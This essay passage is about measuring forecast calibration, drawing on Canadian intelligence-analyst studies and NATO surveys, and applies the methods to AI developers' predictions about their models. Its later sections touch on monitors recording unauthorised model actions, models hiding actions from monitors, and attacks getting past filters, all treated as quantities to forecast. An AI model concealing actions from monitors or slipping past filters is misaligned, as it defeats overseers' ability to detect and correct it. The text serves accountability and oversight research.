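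A company can also pool forecasts about unrelated events. If its staff are well calibrated and give each of 300 checkable events a 1 per cent chance, about three should happen. This tests how the staff use "1 per cent", but not whether they are right about any particular disaster.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Intelligence agencies rarely score their forecasts. One of the few large records comes from a Canadian government unit that assesses events in the Middle East and Africa. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored the forecasts its 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011.

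The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgements. About a quarter explained events instead of predicting them, and 15 per cent were conditional forecasts, about what would follow if something else happened first. That left 2,315 plain forecasts. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts had given 1,943 of these a numerical probability, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. Two experts from outside the unit then decided whether each event had happened. Both checked the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90 per cent. In about a fifth of the forecasts with a numerical probability, the outcome was ambiguous, usually because the wording was too loose. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

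By coincidence, the base uncertainty was the same as in the engineer's case, which makes the other parts easy to compare:

| | Engineer in the example | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Base uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Discrimination | 0.060 | 0.182 |
| Calibration error | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.074 |

The analysts achieved 76 per cent of the possible discrimination, and 94 per cent of their forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Their calibration error was larger than the engineer's, but they made so many forecasts that less than 0.001 of it would be due to luck.

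Most of the error came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are habitually cautious because they must defend their work to managers and sceptical readers, but they did not test this.

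Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct on paper. The researchers replaced each forecast f with a more extreme one, t:

t = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When *a* is set to 2.2, a forecast of 75 per cent becomes about 92 per cent. This adjustment reduced the typical gap between forecasts and results from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But the researchers chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before using it. A simpler version, which kept to the unit's nine values, changed every 10 per cent forecast to zero and every 90 per cent forecast to 100 per cent. An AI company could not safely use that version, because it would change every 10 per cent warning from its staff to zero.

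Caution in the Canadian style is also a problem for danger thresholds, because it pulls high estimates down as well as pushing low ones up. An analyst who should be 95 per cent sure that a model is dangerous, but says 75 per cent, understates the danger.

### Were the questions easy?

Such good scores might only mean that the questions were easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) pointed out that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which is perfect or nearly perfect. The experts who sorted the questions into easier and harder already knew the answers. 96 per cent of the forecasts covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's earlier research, in which political experts did much worse, included many forecasts covering five years or more.

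Base uncertainty measures only how evenly the outcomes were divided, so it can be high even when the questions are easy. A quiz with 50 copies of "Will the sun rise in the east tomorrow?" and 50 of "Will it rise in the west?" has the highest possible base uncertainty, but everyone would get full marks.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked for signs of easy questions in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, which the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The forecasts that the unit presented as its key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, which should be the easy ones, separated events from non-events less well than the others. Both results are evidence against the idea that easy topics explain most of the skill, but they don't rule it out, because an agency's key judgements may be easy too. A stronger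 test would give the same questions to well-read outsiders, or to a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Tetlock and Mellers note that the best teams in an American forecasting tournament got similar scores over similar periods, which suggests that short time limits and good working conditions explain part of the Canadian result.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and again found high accuracy and underconfidence, but also that much of the accuracy disappears if readers supply their own meanings for words like "likely". An AI company's staff could similarly be well calibrated and still mislead its board if the board interprets these words differently.

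### Worse results from a quick survey

National security officials do far worse when they answer quickly and nobody reviews their work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 estimates. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

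The statements that the officials thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96 per cent of them.

These were answers to surveys of 30 to 40 questions, mostly about current facts. The Canadian forecasts came from internal versions of intelligence reports, which analysts normally drafted in consultation with other experts and managers reviewed. This difference in method may explain much of the gap in results, though the questions and the people also differed. A staff survey about a new model is more like the officials' surveys than the Canadian reports, so a company has no good reason to assume that its staff are as careful as the Canadians.

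Two experiments within the study would be easy to copy. In one, some officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, which is an improvement but still worse than answering 50 per cent throughout.

In the other experiment, half of the officials judged how likely a statement was to be true and half judged its opposite, for example whether one armed group had killed more civilians than another. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110, because people tended to favour whichever statement they read. A company that asks its staff only "How likely is it that the model is below the threshold?" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than one that asks how likely it is to be above. The company could put each version to half its staff and check whether the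 average answers add up to 100 per cent.

### Sealed predictions of test results

AI developers can create a record faster than intelligence agencies can, because they run so many tests. In Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, a developer forecasts test results before anyone has run the tests. A regulator might do this as part of deciding whether to license a model:

1. The developer hands over its own test results.
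2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied conditions.
3. The developer reads a description of the new tests in a monitored setting where it cannot run them.
4. It predicts how the model will do on each one.
5. Someone runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer scores badly, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. If the developer runs the tests itself, someone has to make sure it doesn't adjust the results to fit its predictions.

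It is hard to decide what counts as a good result. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time, but if the model passes 90 of 100 tests, someone who always predicts "pass" is right 90 per cent of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer can't beat them, its inside knowledge isn't improving its predictions.

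He also sees a problem with punishing a developer more heavily for underestimating its model than for overestimating it, because the developer could protect itself by overestimating everything. To counter this, a regulator could look for a pattern of overestimates across several rounds, or mark the reasoning as well as the answer.

Chan objects that a developer unsure of its model could run more tests instead of making predictions. That may well be the better use of time when a test can answer the question. But companies rely on judgement mostly where no test exists, and the prediction exercise tests that judgement on questions whose answers can be checked.

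### Forecasting misbehaviour and broken safeguards

OpenAI has already made predictions of this kind about how its models will behave in public use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method. Researchers give an unreleased model the opening parts of real conversations that users had with earlier models. Their prediction is the share of its replies that show a particular kind of misbehaviour. After release, they measure the same behaviour in real use.

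The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the researchers tested their prediction method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any usage data, which stopped them from adjusting the method to fit the results.

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* says the method improved the company's estimates and has informed its release decisions. AlgeriaTech News reports that the method had a "directional accuracy" of 92 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests. If that means correctly predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, it is useful but falls short of calibration, because a forecast that a rate will double gets the direction right even if the rate rises fiftyfold.

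Outsiders don't normally have access to a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chats could be used instead. OpenAI's researchers found that predictions based on public chats were still informative, so independent groups may be able to make their own predictions. Models that use tools are harder to simulate, because the simulation has to imitate the websites, files and programs they would have used.

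Misbehaviour in ordinary chats is common enough to count, so this approach avoids the shortage of data that makes disasters hard to check. Data on rare behaviour is still scarce. If researchers saw no case of a dangerous act in 1.3 million independent conversations, the true rate could still be about 2.3 per million. A service handling a billion conversations could then have about 2,300 cases.

Staff could forecast the same rates before seeing the simulation's results. If their forecasts were no better than the simulation's, a company would have little reason to prefer their opinion on that question.

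A company can also ask for monthly forecasts of how many unauthorised actions its monitors will record and how many attacks will get past its filters. These counts depend on how thoroughly the company checks. If it improves its monitoring, it may find three times as many incidents even though its model's behaviour hasn't changed, and a good forecaster will look too optimistic. The company should therefore keep some checks the same from month to month, and revise old scores when it discovers an incident late.

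### Checking published claims against outside findings

Outsiders can build a record of the claims a company publishes. In 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about the risk from automated research in both reports it reviewed, but thought the second report understated how much research had accelerated. A score based only on the conclusions would give Anthropic full marks both times, despite the understatement.

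Two reports about one company can't show whether it is calibrated, so such a register would need years of claims from several developers. The Canadian study offers a model for building one. When each claim appears, people outside the company would write down what finding would prove it wrong. Two of them would then judge the outcome separately and report how often they agreed. They could also publish the data, as the Canadian researchers did. The entry for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026) in a public data archive lists each forecast with its outcome, rated difficulty and score, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

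Outside reviewers can also be wrong, since they may share the company's mistakes. Claims about safeguards are easier to refute than to confirm. One tester who gets past a filter disproves the claim that nobody can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### Does short-term skill carry over to catastrophes?

Forecasting skill lasts, at least on similar questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time in a two-year tournament where 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. An engineer who predicts this year's test results well will probably predict next year's well too.

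There is much less evidence that such people also judge catastrophic risks better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, about the next few years and the rest of the century. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk.

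This means a company can't settle an argument about catastrophic risk by siding with whoever has the better forecasting record. Skill may still carry over to long-term estimates, but nobody yet knows whose estimates are right, and 38 questions may be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

A strong general record was also little help in forecasting AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Yet over all the questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than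 two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. An AI company should score its staff against rules like these as well as against each other.

Karger and colleagues propose groups of early-warning questions to connect the near future with the distant one. Each question should be closely related to the long-term danger but as unrelated as possible to the other questions, so that every answer adds something new. For the danger that people lose control of an AI system, a company might ask how often its models will hide an action from monitors in the next six months, and how long staff will take to notice. People can score those forecasts soon, but nobody can measure how closely these events are related to a catastrophe that has never happened, so the link remains a matter of judgement.

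A bad record of predictions may be more useful than a good one. If staff can't predict how their model will do on next month's tests, their confidence about how it would behave in a crisis deserves little weight. But staff who predict the tests well may still be wrong about a crisis, because that is harder to predict.

### How to make a record look better than it is

People who know how their forecasts will be scored can improve the score without improving their judgement. The simplest way is to answer easy questions. The engineer in the first example could make 30 more forecasts at 10 per cent about faults she knows the tests won't find. Her table would then show 6 faults in 60 forecasts at 10 per cent, which is perfect calibration. Her Brier score would fall from 0.186 to 0.120, and her discrimination would rise from 25 to 36 per cent of the maximum possible. To prevent this, someone else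 should choose the questions, and the company should compare her with other people who answered the same ones.

Vague wording also protects forecasters, because no one can show that they were wrong. In the larger Canadian set, Mandel and Barnes could not code 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts, or 44 per cent. When they treated these as forecasts of 50 per cent, the unit still did much better than guesswork. But a less careful organisation could hide its worst judgements among the vague ones.

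Outsiders can't reliably guess afterwards what probability a writer meant. In one American study, people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* observes that these estimates strongly matched the readers' own forecasts, so the study may partly have scored the readers' views rather than the reports. Anyone who tried to turn a developer's "low" into a percentage would face the same problem.

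Selective publication can make a poor record look excellent. Suppose a company's staff make 40 forecasts, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 28 (70 per cent) come true. If the company omits ten of the twelve failures from its report, readers see 28 successes in 30, or 93 per cent. The company could prevent suspicion by filing every forecast with an outside body on the day staff make it. If the forecasts are confidential, it could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed, added or removed a forecast.

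Forecasters may also want to change their answers as new evidence comes in, and they often should. But someone who switches from 20 to 95 per cent the day before a result shouldn't get the same credit as someone who said 95 per cent three months earlier. The company should keep a dated copy of every version and score the forecasts as they stood on days it chose in advance.

Excuses made after the outcome is known are another kind of revision. Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters who say that the predicted event almost happened, or that it will happen soon. These forecasters may be right, particularly about near misses, but if the organisers accept such excuses only from people they already trust, the record no longer tests anyone's calibration. The organisers could ask about near misses in a separate question and score the answers by the same rules.

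Changes to a judgement after a private conversation need the most care. If Anthropic had kept its staff's numerical answers from before and after its follow-up messages about Opus 4.6, it could later have scored both sets to learn whether the messages made the answers more accurate or only more reassuring.
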